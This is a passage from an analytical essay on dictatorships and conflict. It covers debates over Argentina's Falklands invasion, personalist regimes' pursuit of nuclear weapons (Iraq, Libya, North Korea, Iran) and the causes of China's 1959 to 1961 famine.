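Weeks regards Argentina as consistent with her theory. She argues that officers see force as a normal tool, doubt that diplomacy works, and belong to services that gain from war and rearmament. Her statistical results are weaker for juntas than for personalist rulers, so her argument about juntas depends partly on this case.

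In the roundtable by Reiter and colleagues, Weisiger objected that it was reasonable, if risky, for the junta to think Britain would accept a bloodless seizure of the islands. British diplomats had said in secret talks that Britain would give up the islands if the inhabitants agreed, and had complained about the inhabitants' reluctance. Since Britain would not force a transfer on them, more talks looked pointless. To retake the islands, Britain would have to land troops thousands of miles from home without a nearby base.

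British pessimism supports him on the military side. Thatcher recalled her defence minister telling her, just before the invasion, that Britain could not retake the islands once Argentina had seized them. Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen count roughly 12,000 Argentine ground troops against 9,500 British, and almost four times as many Argentine planes as British ones. The Argentine inquiry disagreed, judging that Argentina could never have held the islands for long against such an opponent. But its members knew the outcome, which may have made defeat look more certain than it was.

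Weeks replied that she had never called the officers irrational. She argued that leaders deciding on war know so little that they can rationalise many choices, but that civilians in the same position would have been less likely to invade the islands. In her view, civilians would have taken the dispute to the United Nations, where many governments supported decolonisation. They would probably have left the workers on South Georgia and let Britain look like the aggressor if it removed them. They would also have paid attention to politics in London as well as to the number of British ships near the islands.

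The records support part of this reply. The commanders shut civilian officials out, and rushed because they wanted to land before British ships arrived, although Britain had announced naval cuts for later in 1982 and waiting would have improved their odds. Still, Costa Méndez, the foreign minister, attended the decisive meeting, and the minutes record no objection from him. (They list only decisions, so he may have made one.)

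Weisiger also objected that in the same period the junta went along with mediation of a dispute with Chile over the Beagle Channel, despite an outcome unfavourable to Argentina. Officers who distrusted diplomacy on principle should have fought there too. The obvious difference is that Chile had an army on Argentina's border, far stronger than the few dozen marines in the Falklands. The junta's military outlook may have made force more attractive, but the apparent ease of the operation mattered as well.

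### Gambling for resurrection

Goemans explains the invasion as a gamble for resurrection by Galtieri, who in this account feared losing power if nothing changed.

Suppose a leader has an 80 percent chance of being overthrown if he stays at peace. Victory in a war would make him safe, and defeat would bring him down. If he cares only about staying in power, he will fight whenever he thinks his chance of winning is above 20 percent. A leader with only a 10 percent chance of being overthrown in peacetime would need a chance of winning above 90 percent.

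The gamble depends on what Goemans calls the truncation of punishment, which means that a leader who already expects exile or prison has little more to lose from a defeat. If his colleagues would instead punish a lost war twice as harshly as any other failure, the leader in the first example would need a 60 percent chance of winning before he fought.

This weakens the argument that accountability prevents war, because colleagues may also remove a leader for doing nothing. A leader in Galtieri's position could be more willing to fight than a secure dictator with the same forces and enemy.

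Goemans used figures on the fate of leaders to show that Galtieri had reason to be afraid. Between 1945 and 1982, 121 South American leaders lost office.

| How they lost office | Share of the 121 | Share of that group who suffered punishment |
|---|---|---|
| By regular means | 60% | About 10%, all by exile |
| By irregular means, such as a coup | About 38% | 76%, mostly by exile |

The remaining few retired through ill health. Of those who left irregularly, 52 percent went into exile, 15 percent to prison and 2 percent to their deaths. (These shares fall slightly short of the 76 percent total that Goemans gives.)

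The figures show that a coup was dangerous for its victim, but they cover every kind of leader. Weeks looked only at earlier members of Argentina's juntas and the leaders of similar regimes nearby, and found that officers seldom punished the colleagues they deposed. These cases seem closer to Galtieri's. Soldiers who overthrow an elected president have a reason to exile him, because his voters may want him back, but a general replaced by other generals is much less of a threat. Goemans noted that Galtieri did go to prison. Weeks answered that he was imprisoned only after democracy returned, and for invading the islands, so it isn't evidence of what would have happened to him if he hadn't invaded.

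Arquilla and Moyano Rasmussen reject the view, held by many writers, that the invasion was an attempt to distract Argentines from unemployment and inflation. The regime had kidnapped and tortured at least 7,840 people, and had frightened the rest of the country so thoroughly that it could govern without being liked. The best-known protest, a labour demonstration on 30 March, took place two days after the invasion fleet had sailed. These are good arguments against the idea that the invasion was a panicked reaction to public protest, but they do not address Goemans's version, in which the danger to Galtieri came from his colleague Anaya.

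Several historians whom Goemans cites believe that Anaya backed Galtieri for president on condition that he act on the Falklands. If so, Galtieri risked his job by delaying. Weeks says her own theory implies that he had to satisfy Anaya, but she disagrees about motive. She thinks the commanders wanted the islands before they came to power and expected to succeed, whereas a desperate gambler would have fought despite expecting to fail. She found no evidence that Galtieri thought the operation hopeless, and the CIA's source described him as certain that it would work. But a gamble for resurrection can have good odds, provided that the danger of staying at peace made the leader accept a risk he would otherwise have refused.

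According to La Nación, Lami Dozo later had someone investigate when the other two junta members began discussing the islands, and concluded that they had started in April 1981, eight months before Galtieri became president. This supports Weeks, although Lami Dozo had an interest in showing that the idea was not his. The same article reports that Anaya told another admiral that the regime had deteriorated badly and needed something to unite society, and that "that element is Malvinas". Weeks attributes Anaya's enthusiasm largely to his naval background, but Anaya's reported words suggest that he also wanted to rescue the regime. Juan Bautista Yofre explains the invasion the same way in a book summarised by MercoPress (2011).

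The officers shared a reason to want the regime saved, because an elected government might put them on trial for the kidnappings and killings. So the gamble may have been more the junta's than Galtieri's. Neither account has firm evidence of what he privately feared, but in both, the people who could remove him pushed him towards war.

### Japan, 1937 to 1941

Japan's leaders were under similar pressure when they went to war with China in 1937 and attacked the United States and European colonies in 1941. The constitution of 1889 let the army or navy bring down a cabinet by withdrawing its minister or refusing to name one, and the services used this power several times, including in 1937 and 1940. So a prime minister who resisted the army could lose office for keeping the peace, as Galtieri might have.

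Leaders had less control over the military in Japan than in Argentina. Galtieri and his colleagues ordered the invasion of the Falklands themselves, while Japanese officers in the field escalated border fighting with the Soviet Union against their government's wishes. In 1931 the Japanese army in Manchuria had gone further, starting a war in defiance of the prime minister's direct orders.

Weeks classifies Japan as a party regime in 1931 and a junta by 1937. In the roundtable by Reiter and colleagues, Downes asked what had changed, since no coup had succeeded in between and the army and navy had held their veto since 1889. He thought 1941, when General Tojo Hideki became prime minister, was a more natural date for the change. Weeks pointed to the violence of 1932 and 1936 and to the growing number of officers in important ministries. She accepted that, given the older veto, such a regime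 is hard to fit into four categories.

The choice of date affects how peaceful party regimes appear. Weeks classifies Japan as a party regime in 1931, so by her account one of the most consequential acts of aggression of the 1930s, the seizure of Manchuria, began under the type of dictatorship she considers least likely to fight. But if the army could already bring down governments that year, the seizure is weak evidence of how civilian party leaders behave when they control their soldiers.

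## Nuclear weapons: who seeks them and who succeeds

Building a nuclear weapon takes years, costs a great deal and often brings sanctions, so colleagues who dislike the idea have time to object. A ruler whom nobody can overrule should therefore find it easier to try. Most earlier statistical studies found that the type of government made little difference, but *Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2014), which examined personalist dictatorships separately, concluded that they are substantially more likely than other governments to pursue nuclear weapons. Several of these regimes have also been very bad at building them.

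### What a bomb offers a personalist ruler

The draft of *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks 2012) argues that any government with a stronger enemy may want a nuclear deterrent to protect the country, but personalist rulers have a further reason, which is to protect themselves. Their aggression and their treatment of their own people make foreign intervention more likely. A strong army could deter intervention but might also overthrow them, whereas a nuclear programme puts the new military power in the hands of scientists. Once the weapon exists, foreign governments may hesitate even to sponsor a revolt, because they can't be sure who would end up with the warheads.

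Way and Weeks also think that personalist rulers tend to be grandiose and to treat national achievements as their own. This part of the argument relies on psychological profiles of a few notorious dictators and is hard to test.

Such a ruler also has fewer people around him who can object to the cost. An estimate quoted in the draft put North Korea's spending on nuclear weapons at $700 million a year, nearly 2 percent of its economy, which is about the share an average country spends on its entire defence. Sanctions may hurt the country without hurting the ruler, who can take his share of the revenue first and blame foreigners for the shortages.

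The point about sanctions is open to doubt. Abel Escribà-Folch and Joseph Wright found that sanctions destabilise personalist dictators more than party or military rulers, perhaps because personalist dictators depend on foreign income to pay their supporters. Way and Weeks answer that other rulers may risk sanctions only when they have strong support at home, which would make them look more resilient to sanctions than they are.

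The two motives are also hard to tell apart in practice. *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (Miller and Narang 2018) argues that North Korea mainly wanted to deter an American invasion and reunification on South Korean terms. Any government in Pyongyang would have had that reason. The personal motive has become easier to see since Saddam Hussein and Muammar Qaddafi died. The Wilson Center observes that these two dictators, who had ended their nuclear programmes, lost their regimes and their lives within a decade, which gives other dictators a personal interest in keeping their own programmes.

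### The statistical comparison

The draft's data record whether each country was pursuing nuclear weapons in each year from 1946 to 2009. A country leaves the data once it has a bomb. Way and Weeks use the eight-question index to measure personalism up to 1999 and a related dataset for later years.

Secrecy makes it hard to say when a programme began, or whether a government ever had one, so they ran their tests with two lists of dates. One, by Sonali Singh and Way, includes Egypt and Libya among the countries that pursued nuclear weapons. The other, by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, leaves out both but includes Sweden and Yugoslavia.

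| Result in the 2012 draft | Singh and Way's dates | Jo and Gartzke's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of years with pursuit, personalist regimes | 7% | 5.4% |
| Share of years with pursuit, all other regimes | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Odds of pursuit relative to other regimes, narrowest sample | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| Odds of pursuit relative to other regimes, simplest model | 11 | 25 |
| Chance of starting a programme in a given year, relative to other regimes | 2.5 to 3.0 times | 2.4 to 3.2 times |

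Pursuit was two to three times as common under personalist rulers, going by the shares in the first two rows, which are simple counts. The odds come from models that adjust for other differences between countries. Other dictatorships did not differ significantly from democracies, which helps explain why earlier studies that grouped all dictatorships together found so little.

The estimated odds vary a lot with the years and countries included. The models that give the lower figures use economic statistics, so they leave out the years after 2000, for which those statistics were missing. They also leave out very small economies. Way and Weeks attribute almost all of the drop from the simplest model's estimate to these lost observations rather than to the added variables. In the missing years, Libya gave up its programme and North Korea tested a bomb. The exact size of an estimate means little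 if a few years of data on a few countries can double or quadruple it.

### Which differences to adjust for

Way and Weeks deliberately left some common adjustments, including one for past conflict, out of their main models. Earlier studies usually compared countries with similar records of conflict, on the reasonable assumption that a country with many enemies has more use for a bomb. But personalist rulers start more disputes than most other governments. If those disputes are part of the reason they want nuclear weapons, comparing only countries with similar numbers of disputes leaves out part of the effect of personalist rule.

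Suppose, for example, that 60 out of 100 personalist regimes have a dangerous rivalry, compared with 20 out of 100 other regimes. Suppose also that any government with such a rivalry has a 10 percent chance of seeking a bomb, and any government without one has a 2 percent chance. About seven of the personalist regimes will then seek a bomb, compared with about four of the others. But a researcher who compares only countries with rivalries, or only countries without them, will find no difference between the two groups of regimes.

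That researcher is wrong if the rulers created the rivalries, because personalist rule then almost doubles the number of programmes. If the rivalries came first and helped these rulers take power, as Kim argued about territorial threats and military regimes, personalist rule has no effect in this example.

The draft's main models avoid the problem by measuring danger as the number of countries that border a state or lie within 25 miles of it by sea, a number that a ruler can hardly change. This measure is crude, because it treats a friendly neighbour like a hostile one. But Way and Weeks also tried the usual measures of rivalries and disputes, and the estimated effect of personalism rose, so their finding doesn't depend on leaving those measures out.

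### Few countries and slow programmes

The evidence comes from few countries. Singh and Way list 18, besides the United States, that pursued nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2009. The personalist ones include Iraq under Saddam, Libya under Qaddafi, Egypt under Nasser, North Korea, the Soviet Union under Stalin and China under Mao. The result held when Way and Weeks dropped Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran from the data one at a time. They did not report dropping several at once, which would be a harder test.

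Their within-country estimates were also positive and larger than the pooled ones, whereas comparable estimates for militarized disputes mostly shrank. But the nuclear estimates use only 771 country-years with one list of dates and 657 with the other.

Counting years of pursuit creates another problem, because a failing programme can last much longer than a successful one. By Singh and Way's dates, Stalin pursued the bomb for four years and Mao for nine before their countries acquired it and left the data. North Korea pursued it for 26 years, and Libya for 34 without success. Personalist rulers could therefore account for many years of pursuit because their programmes took longer, even if they were no more likely than other rulers to start one.

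In one test, Way and Weeks counted years of possessing nuclear weapons as well as years of pursuing them, which added decades of data from countries that succeeded, such as Britain and France. Personalist regimes were still more likely to be pursuing or possessing nuclear weapons.

Their second test looked only at when programmes started. It used a Cox model, which in its simplest form says that a country that has not yet started a programme will do so in year t with probability

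h(t) for other regimes, and r × h(t) for personalist regimes

Here h(t) can vary over time in any way, and the researchers estimate r. A country drops out once its programme begins, so the programme's length no longer affects the estimate. Across eight versions of the model, estimates of r ranged from 2.4 to 3.2. One list had only 17 programme starts and the other 15, and just four of the eight estimates were statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

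Slowness alone therefore probably doesn't explain the result. But a ratio of about three is a better guide to whether a ruler will decide to seek a bomb than an odds ratio of five or six. Starting a programme is also rare. If other governments had a 0.2 percent chance of starting one each year, roughly the average rate in these data, and personalist regimes had a 0.6 percent chance, about 4 percent of other governments and 11 percent of personalist regimes would start one within twenty years.

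### Why Iraq and Libya failed

The political scientist Jacques Hymans argues that dictatorships run on personal ties are especially bad at nuclear projects, which require scientists, engineers and soldiers to cooperate for years. In Miller and Narang's summary, he blames paranoid and incompetent leaders who interfere.

In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2016) drew on archives and interviews with people who had worked in Iraq and Libya. She found that both rulers largely neglected their nuclear programmes. They had weakened the state to protect themselves, which left few competent institutions to plan a programme or check its progress. Most of the time the scientists managed themselves and told their leaders only what suited them.

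Israel destroyed an Iraqi research reactor in June 1981, which made Saddam more determined to get a bomb. In 1985 his leading scientists promised him a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody wanted to tell him. When they could no longer hide the delay, they blamed another agency, but Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, ran that agency, and Saddam put Kamil in charge of the nuclear programme.

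Kamil threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays, but never did. He also ignored Saddam's rule against seeking help abroad and bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere. The programme had begun to make progress when Saddam invaded Kuwait in 1990. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons during the 1990s if he had not invaded.

Hymans's explanation fits this history poorly, since the programme improved after a member of the ruling family took a closer interest in it. The history is a good example of the information problem. Braut-Hegghammer adds in Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016) that Saddam realised the scientists were hiding things, but he lacked the means to audit them. Bad management delayed Iraq's bomb, but it was the decision to invade Kuwait, and the war and inspections that followed,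 that ended the programme.

Libya never came close to building a nuclear weapon. Qaddafi had dismantled most state institutions in the 1970s, and he distrusted universities as a source of opposition, so the country had few scientists. Some didn't turn up for work because of the commute, or because they had taken second jobs to supplement their low pay. The regime could hardly dismiss them because it had nobody to replace them. Staff left expensive equipment in boxes for fear that the unstable electricity supply would break it, and sand clogged the pipes of the research reactor. Throughout the 1980s, scientists worked on centrifuges for enriching uranium but produced nothing usable.

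Both rulers also had other priorities, including wars with their neighbours and threats at home. Qaddafi spent much of the 1990s pursuing nuclear weapons while offering to stop in return for better relations with the United States.

Personalist rule does not always ruin the state. Way and Weeks point out that Stalin dominated the Soviet Union while keeping a highly developed bureaucracy. The Soviet Union had a bomb by 1949, and Mao's China had one by 1964. Counting North Korea, three of the six personalist seekers listed earlier succeeded. According to Miller and Narang, about ten of the thirty or so states that ever began a programme did. The numbers are too small, and the lists too different, to show that personalist rulers succeed more often, but they don't support the view that such rulers usually fail. State capacity seems to explain the difference between Stalin and Qaddafi better than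 the degree of personal power does.

### Why North Korea succeeded

Hymans described North Korea as an ideal example of the kind of regime he expected to fail. He called its first nuclear test, in 2006, "an embarrassing technical failure", and in 2012 he still doubted that the country had weapons it could use in battle. The 2006 test yielded less than one kiloton. A test in September 2017 yielded well over 100, and that year North Korea also tested missiles able to reach the United States.

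In Good Authority's *Why North Korea succeeded at getting nuclear weapons* (2018), Braut-Hegghammer gives three reasons for the country's success. Kim Jong Un, who took over in late 2011, made nuclear weapons and missiles his main goal. He purged other institutions but spared the scientists, gave them better food and housing, and tolerated failed tests as part of learning. North Korea had also spent decades learning to make things for itself, while Libya bought equipment that its staff struggled to operate.

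The first two reasons help explain the rapid progress after 2011, but they can't explain the 2006 test, which took place under Kim's father. Self-reliance began much earlier. China and the Soviet Union refused to help North Korea build a bomb in the 1960s, though Moscow trained its nuclear scientists. By the end of the 1970s Kim Il Sung had ordered a reactor that ran on natural uranium and needed no heavy water, so that the country would depend less on imports.

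Braut-Hegghammer doesn't apply her theory of weak states to North Korea, because she considers it a strong one. Miller and Narang question this, arguing that a strong state should have been able to prevent the famine of the 1990s, which killed hundreds of thousands of people and perhaps millions. They also note that the nuclear programme advanced fastest while the government's control over the economy was weakening. But a government that can't or won't feed its people may still be able to run one well-funded project. However, calling North Korea strong only because its programme worked would make the theory impossible to disprove.

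Another possibility is that North Korea succeeded because nobody stopped it. 38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026) argues that Israel was willing to risk war to stop Iraq, Syria and Iran, while South Korea was not willing to risk one to stop the North. In June 1994, South Korean President Kim Young-sam pleaded with Washington not to bomb the reactor at Yongbyon. Years later, he reportedly told an American diplomat that everyone would have been better off if the strike had gone ahead.

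This explanation works better for Syria, whose reactor Israel destroyed in 2007, than for Iraq, where the 1981 attack increased Saddam's determination and the programme continued for another decade. It doesn't explain Libya's failure either. But military risk clearly mattered in Korea, where almost all of the South lies within range of the North's artillery and short-range missiles. Narang also argues that protection by the Soviet Union and later China let North Korea produce plutonium before the United States was ready to act.

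Personalist rule may have helped mainly by keeping North Korea's slow programme going long enough to produce a bomb. If colleagues had been able to remove the Kims, they might have abandoned the programme during the famine, or traded it for aid and recognition. Kim Jong Il did freeze plutonium production under a 1994 agreement with the United States, but later that decade he secretly acquired equipment for enriching uranium.

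### Former rebels

*When Leaders Matter* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz 2013) argues that leaders who took part in a rebellion before taking office are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons because they know how easily a government can fall, distrust allies' promises of protection, and tolerate risk. The paper defines rebels broadly enough to include Charles de Gaulle, who fought the German occupation of France.

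One study covered 1,322 leaders who held office between 1945 and 2000, of whom 41, in 16 countries, pursued nuclear weapons. In its model, with other factors held at typical values, a former rebel has nearly a 25 percent chance of pursuing the bomb in a given year, compared with about 4 percent for other leaders. Both figures are high because the calculation assumes that no time has passed since the last year of pursuit, so the ratio between them, 6.4, is more informative.

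This finding matters for the selection effect because Stalin, Mao, Nasser, Saddam, Qaddafi and Kim Il Sung were all former rebels. Fuhrmann and Horowitz therefore included both rebel experience and personalist rule in one model. Rebel experience remained a strong predictor. The odds for personalist regimes were about 2.9 times those for other regimes, but the difference was only marginally significant.

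Rebellion comes before a leader takes power, so it is reasonable to adjust for it when estimating the effect of personalist rule. But the same model adjusts for alliances, trade and membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, all of which a ruler can influence. By Way and Weeks's reasoning, this could distort the estimate for personalism, so the comparison weakens their case but does not refute it.

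Counting each leader separately exaggerates how many independent decisions former rebels made to pursue nuclear weapons. Of the 41 leaders who pursued them, 29 were former rebels, but 14 of these governed France in the 1950s or Yugoslavia, where several leaders in turn inherited the same programme. Fuhrmann and Horowitz found similar results when they left out the French leaders, and when they looked only at who started programmes.

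Rebel experience also mattered in regimes that were not personalist. France, India and Israel were democracies when former rebels led them towards nuclear weapons, so elections and colleagues did not reliably stop such leaders.

### Iran and other countries close to a bomb

Some countries can make the material for a bomb without having built one. Researchers call this nuclear latency, and often measure it by whether a country has plants that enrich uranium or extract plutonium. In data for 1945 to 2000, an otherwise typical country had about a 10 percent chance of having such plants under a personalist regime, compared with about 5 percent under any other type of regime.

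Latency also seems to make personalist rulers more likely to start militarized disputes. The effect grows with a regime's personalism score, but it differs clearly from zero only above about two-thirds of the scale, and only by a lenient statistical standard. In one alternative analysis, it narrowly failed to meet even that standard. A ruler already inclined to use force may feel safer when he could soon have a bomb, and his subordinates may be afraid to tell him that he isn't safer, but the evidence for this is suggestive at best.

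Iran, which has had a latent nuclear capability for years, doesn't fit the personalist pattern neatly. Way and Weeks do not count it as personalist, even under Ayatollah Khomeini, though they acknowledge that many scholars would. Sources also differ on which ruler began pursuing a weapon. Jo and Gartzke date the start to 1974, under the shah, Singh and Way to 1985, under Khomeini, and Fuhrmann and Horowitz to 1989, under President Rafsanjani. If Way and Weeks are right about Iran, it shows that a regime whose insiders can restrain the leader may still pursue the bomb for decades.

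Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and attacks hit nuclear sites again in a war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran has not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) return to the sites bombed in 2025. The IAEA is also concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 but has never let the agency inspect, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

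In November 2026 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the country was under military threat (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The bombing destroyed or badly damaged much of Iran's enrichment capacity, but without inspections outsiders can't tell how much of the programme survives.

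### Would one-man control make nuclear use more likely?

Nobody has good evidence on whether personalist rulers are more likely to use nuclear weapons. Only the United States, a democracy, has used them in war, and it did so in 1945. An American president can still order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, so one person can control the launch decision in a democracy too.

Stalin, Mao and the last two Kims were personalist rulers with nuclear weapons for about 36 years in total, and none of them used the weapons. That record is too short to rule out an annual risk that would be intolerable over a few decades. Even if the risk had been 8 percent a year, there would have been about a one in twenty chance of 36 years without nuclear use. With twenty years of Putin's Russia added, the same would still be true of a risk of about 5 percent a year.

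In theory, the information problem could lead a ruler to believe that a nuclear threat will work when it won't, and a gamble for resurrection would be far more dangerous with nuclear weapons. But a ruler who wanted the bomb to survive has a strong reason not to invite nuclear retaliation. Which of these matters more may depend on how close he thinks he is to being overthrown.

Way and Weeks warn that if North Korea's regime collapsed, a rogue military faction or terrorists could get hold of its nuclear weapons. Fear of this helps protect the regime from foreign attempts to overthrow it, but would not prevent a coup or revolt.

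## China's Great Leap Forward and the famine of 1959 to 1961

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to raise China's farm and industrial output within a few years. It led to a famine that killed between 16.5 million and 45 million people, most of them in the countryside. Mao dominated the government but ruled through a large, disciplined party, so researchers disagree about whether to class his regime as personalist. The famine therefore raises the question of how much of a disaster comes from the ruler and how much from the organisation that carries out his orders.

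### How the policy killed

By the end of the 1950s the Communist Party had merged China's farms into collectives and then into much larger communes. It had abolished private land, banned grain markets and forbidden families to store their own grain. Peasants ate in communal kitchens and could not move away to look for food. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) points out that this left the government as the only insurer against a bad harvest.

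The Great Leap Forward made bad harvests more likely because officials moved farm workers into steelmaking and other industry, and made those who stayed try new methods that lowered yields. Bad weather reduced harvests further. In the 19 provinces that Meng and colleagues study, the grain harvest fell from 142 million tons in 1958 to 123 million in 1959 and 106 million in 1960.

Official reports showed enormous growth in harvests. Local officials competed to announce record yields, which they called "satellites", and the party newspaper, the *People's Daily*, celebrated them in hundreds of articles. National figures overstated the harvest by 88 percent in 1958 and 59 percent in 1959, according to estimates quoted in *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025).

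The exaggeration was deadly because the state took 80 to 90 percent of a collective's apparent surplus grain. Suppose a collective harvests 100 tons and needs 80 for food and seed. If its officials report the truth, the surplus is 20 tons, and the state takes 17 (85 percent) and leaves 83. If they report 150 tons, the apparent surplus is 70, and the state takes about 60 and leaves about 40, half of what the collective needs.

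The state collected much less grain than the inflated reports implied, but it still took too much. Its share of the harvest in the 19 provinces rose from 15 percent in 1957 to 24 percent in 1959. When officials couldn't fill their quotas, they accused farmers of hiding grain, searched their homes and cut off their rations. The state used the grain to feed the cities, pay for imported machinery and build up reserves. Village stores from the 1959 harvest ran out early in 1960, and deaths peaked that spring. Most of the victims starved, and relatively few died of disease compared with other famines.

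### Why the death estimates differ

In 1981, Ansley Coale estimated 16.5 million deaths. Judith Banister put the figure at 30 million in 1987, and Frank Dikötter put it at 45 million in 2010. Recent figures still differ. Work by He and Wu refers to more than 30 million, while Rothschild's *State Repression and Selective Expression* (2025) gives a figure of up to 45 million.

All such estimates subtract the deaths that would have happened anyway from the deaths that did happen, and both numbers are uncertain. In He and Wu's county records, the average death rate was 18 per thousand in 1959, 28 in 1960 and 16 in 1961, compared with 10 to 13 in ordinary years. In a population of about 650 million, those rates imply roughly 15 million extra deaths if the normal rate was 13, and 21 million if it was 10. (The calculation is rough, because the averages give small counties the same weight as large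 ones.)

Estimates of 30 or 45 million can therefore be right only if many deaths never reached these records. That is plausible, because officials who had made up harvest figures also had reason to hide deaths, but nobody can directly measure how many they hid. Later censuses confirm the scale of the disaster without relying on those officials. In them, He and Wu found that the groups born during the famine were 26 percent smaller than those born just before it. But some of the missing people were never born, so a census can't give an exact death toll either.

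### The Lushan meeting

In July 1959 party leaders met at Lushan, a mountain resort in Jiangxi province. The party had already begun to correct some of the Leap's excesses. That spring it had ordered commune officials to return property they had seized from villages, and about half the communal kitchens had closed. Li Rui, one of Mao's secretaries, recalls in Time's *No Dissent* that the mood was upbeat at first and that he expected the Central Committee to moderate the policy.

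Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, then wrote Mao a private letter criticising the Leap. Liu Shaoqi, China's head of state, later listed complaints like Peng's: that the steel drive had lost more than it gained, that the kitchens didn't work, and that the party had set up the communes too early. According to Meng and colleagues, Peng is the only senior leader known to have raised the possibility of famine.

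Mao circulated the letter among the leaders and replied on 23 July. In his *Speech At The Lushan Conference* (1959), he told his colleagues to listen to unpleasant words, then said that he always attacked back when people attacked him. He played down the shortages as "too few vegetables, too few hair-grips, no soap". He said the critics were not rightists but were only "thirty kilometres away" from being rightists.

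Mao also threatened that if nine out of ten things the government did were bad and the press reported them all, the government would deserve to fall, and he would go to the countryside and lead the peasants against it. He said he expected the army to follow him, but would raise another if it didn't. Since his main critic was the defence minister, this came close to asking the generals to choose between the two men.

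Peng and his allies soon lost their posts. By September Peng was thanking Mao and calling the party's criticism of him "absolutely necessary", in a letter printed with Mao's comment of 9 September 1959 in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*. In a speech two days later, also in the *Selected Works*, Mao mocked people who had sat through earlier meetings with "not a murmur" and then complained when things went wrong. Mao's criticism was partly fair, because Peng had attended four conferences on the Leap without objecting. But Peng's punishment gave other officials even more reason to keep quiet.

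The party began a campaign against "right deviation" and ended its spring retreat. Local officials reopened communal kitchens. Anyone who reported a poor harvest that autumn risked the same label as Peng. Many leaders in Beijing did not believe output had fallen, or blamed any shortfall on weak enforcement of collective farming.

The timing made this especially harmful because in July the leaders still had about three months to lower the quotas before the state collected its grain in October and November. Instead they took a larger share of a smaller harvest. In He and Wu's county averages, about three-fifths of the extra deaths of 1959 to 1961 occurred in 1960.

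### Quotas that ignored the harvest

Meng and colleagues argue that the way the state set its quotas would have caused many deaths even without the political campaign. They calculate that rural China as a whole kept enough grain in 1959 to provide about 2,330 calories per person per day, nearly three times the 804 they think people needed to stay alive. If so, the famine happened because some areas kept far too little grain.

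"The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961" found that death rates during the famine were higher in provinces that produced more grain per person, which was not the case in ordinary years. Because official harvest figures from the Leap are unreliable, the paper estimated each province's production from its weather, soil, land area and rural population. It found a similar pattern across 511 counties, using the number of survivors from each birth year in the 1990 census.

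Their explanation is that the government fixed each area's quota in advance. Verifying a harvest often took more than a year, so the government based the quotas on production from two or more years earlier. They illustrate the effect with two invented regions that each need 100 tons of food.

| Tons of grain | Productive region | Poorer region |
|---|---|---|
| Normal harvest | 250 | 170 |
| Quota fixed in advance | 106 | 29 |
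| Left after a normal harvest | 144 | 141 |
| Harvest in a bad year (20 percent lower) | 200 | 136 |
| Left after a bad harvest | 94 | 107 |

In the bad year the two regions together keep 201 tons, just enough for everyone, but the productive region goes hungry because it loses more grain from the same 20 percent fall and its quota doesn't change.

Meng and colleagues estimated how many deaths this caused by comparing each province's expected harvest with its actual one and measuring how much death rates rose as the gap grew. Fixed quotas account for 32 to 43 percent of the famine's deaths, depending on which other factors the model includes. This range includes deaths from the state taking too much grain and from its delay in sending food back, which the data can't separate.

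The claim that villages had three times the food they needed is probably too strong. The 804-calorie requirement is an average that includes children and old people, but it still seems very low for a population doing heavy farm work. The calculation also counts seed grain as food. Using county records, He and Wu found that the average county kept less than 165 kilograms of grain per person in the famine years, or about 1,620 calories a day, which they consider close to subsistence. At that level, even a modest mistake in a quota could cause deaths. Unequal quotas would still explain why some places suffered much more than others, but the overall shortage would matter more than Meng and colleagues suggest.

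### Officials who did more than Mao asked

Officials lied about harvests and searched starving households for grain, which fixed quotas do not explain. He and Wu attribute this behaviour partly to fear. In 1957, after inviting criticism of the party, Mao punished the critics in the Anti-Rightist Campaign, which branded nearly half a million people as enemies. Many were local officials, and objecting to grain policy was one of the main reasons people were targeted.

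He and Wu collected victim counts for 1,389 counties from local histories and compared how grain collection and death rates changed in each county between 1954 and 1961. Before the Leap, counties with more victims had looked much like the others. During the Leap, their officials exaggerated harvests more often and took more grain. Having 226 victims rather than 55 raised the chance that a county's villagers were left with less than 165 kilograms of grain each by 11 percentage points, and raised the death rate in a famine year from about 26 to 28 per thousand.

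That is a small part of the total, though He and Wu think missing records make their estimate too low. Their study covers the purge of 1957, so it can only suggest what the purge after Lushan did. They found no sign that the 1957 purge brought in a different kind of county leader, so it seems to have worked by frightening the officials who stayed. In Egorov and Sonin's model of loyalty and competence, by contrast, the damage comes from the ruler choosing less able people.

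Provincial leaders' ambition may also have worsened the famine. Kung and Chen (2011), in *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with provinces led by alternate members, who ranked just below them. Alternates had more to gain by impressing Mao, because full membership brought far greater status and privileges, while few full members could hope to reach the Politburo. Kung and Chen reported that alternates' provinces had about 3 percent more excess grain collection and about 1.1 more deaths per thousand people, and that rank explained nearly 17 percent of the excess death rate.

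These numbers are no longer safe to use, because the American Political Science Review's *Expression of Concern* (2023) warned that the article may contain errors, including wrongly calculated indicators, that make its core findings unreliable, and the original data are unavailable. A follow-up study, Kung's *The Emperor Strikes Back* (2014), compared leaders ranked close to the line between alternate and full membership, who should have been similar in other ways. The gap in grain collection between alternates and full members near that line was three times the gap between the two groups as a whole. But China had only about two dozen provinces, so few leaders can have been close to the line.

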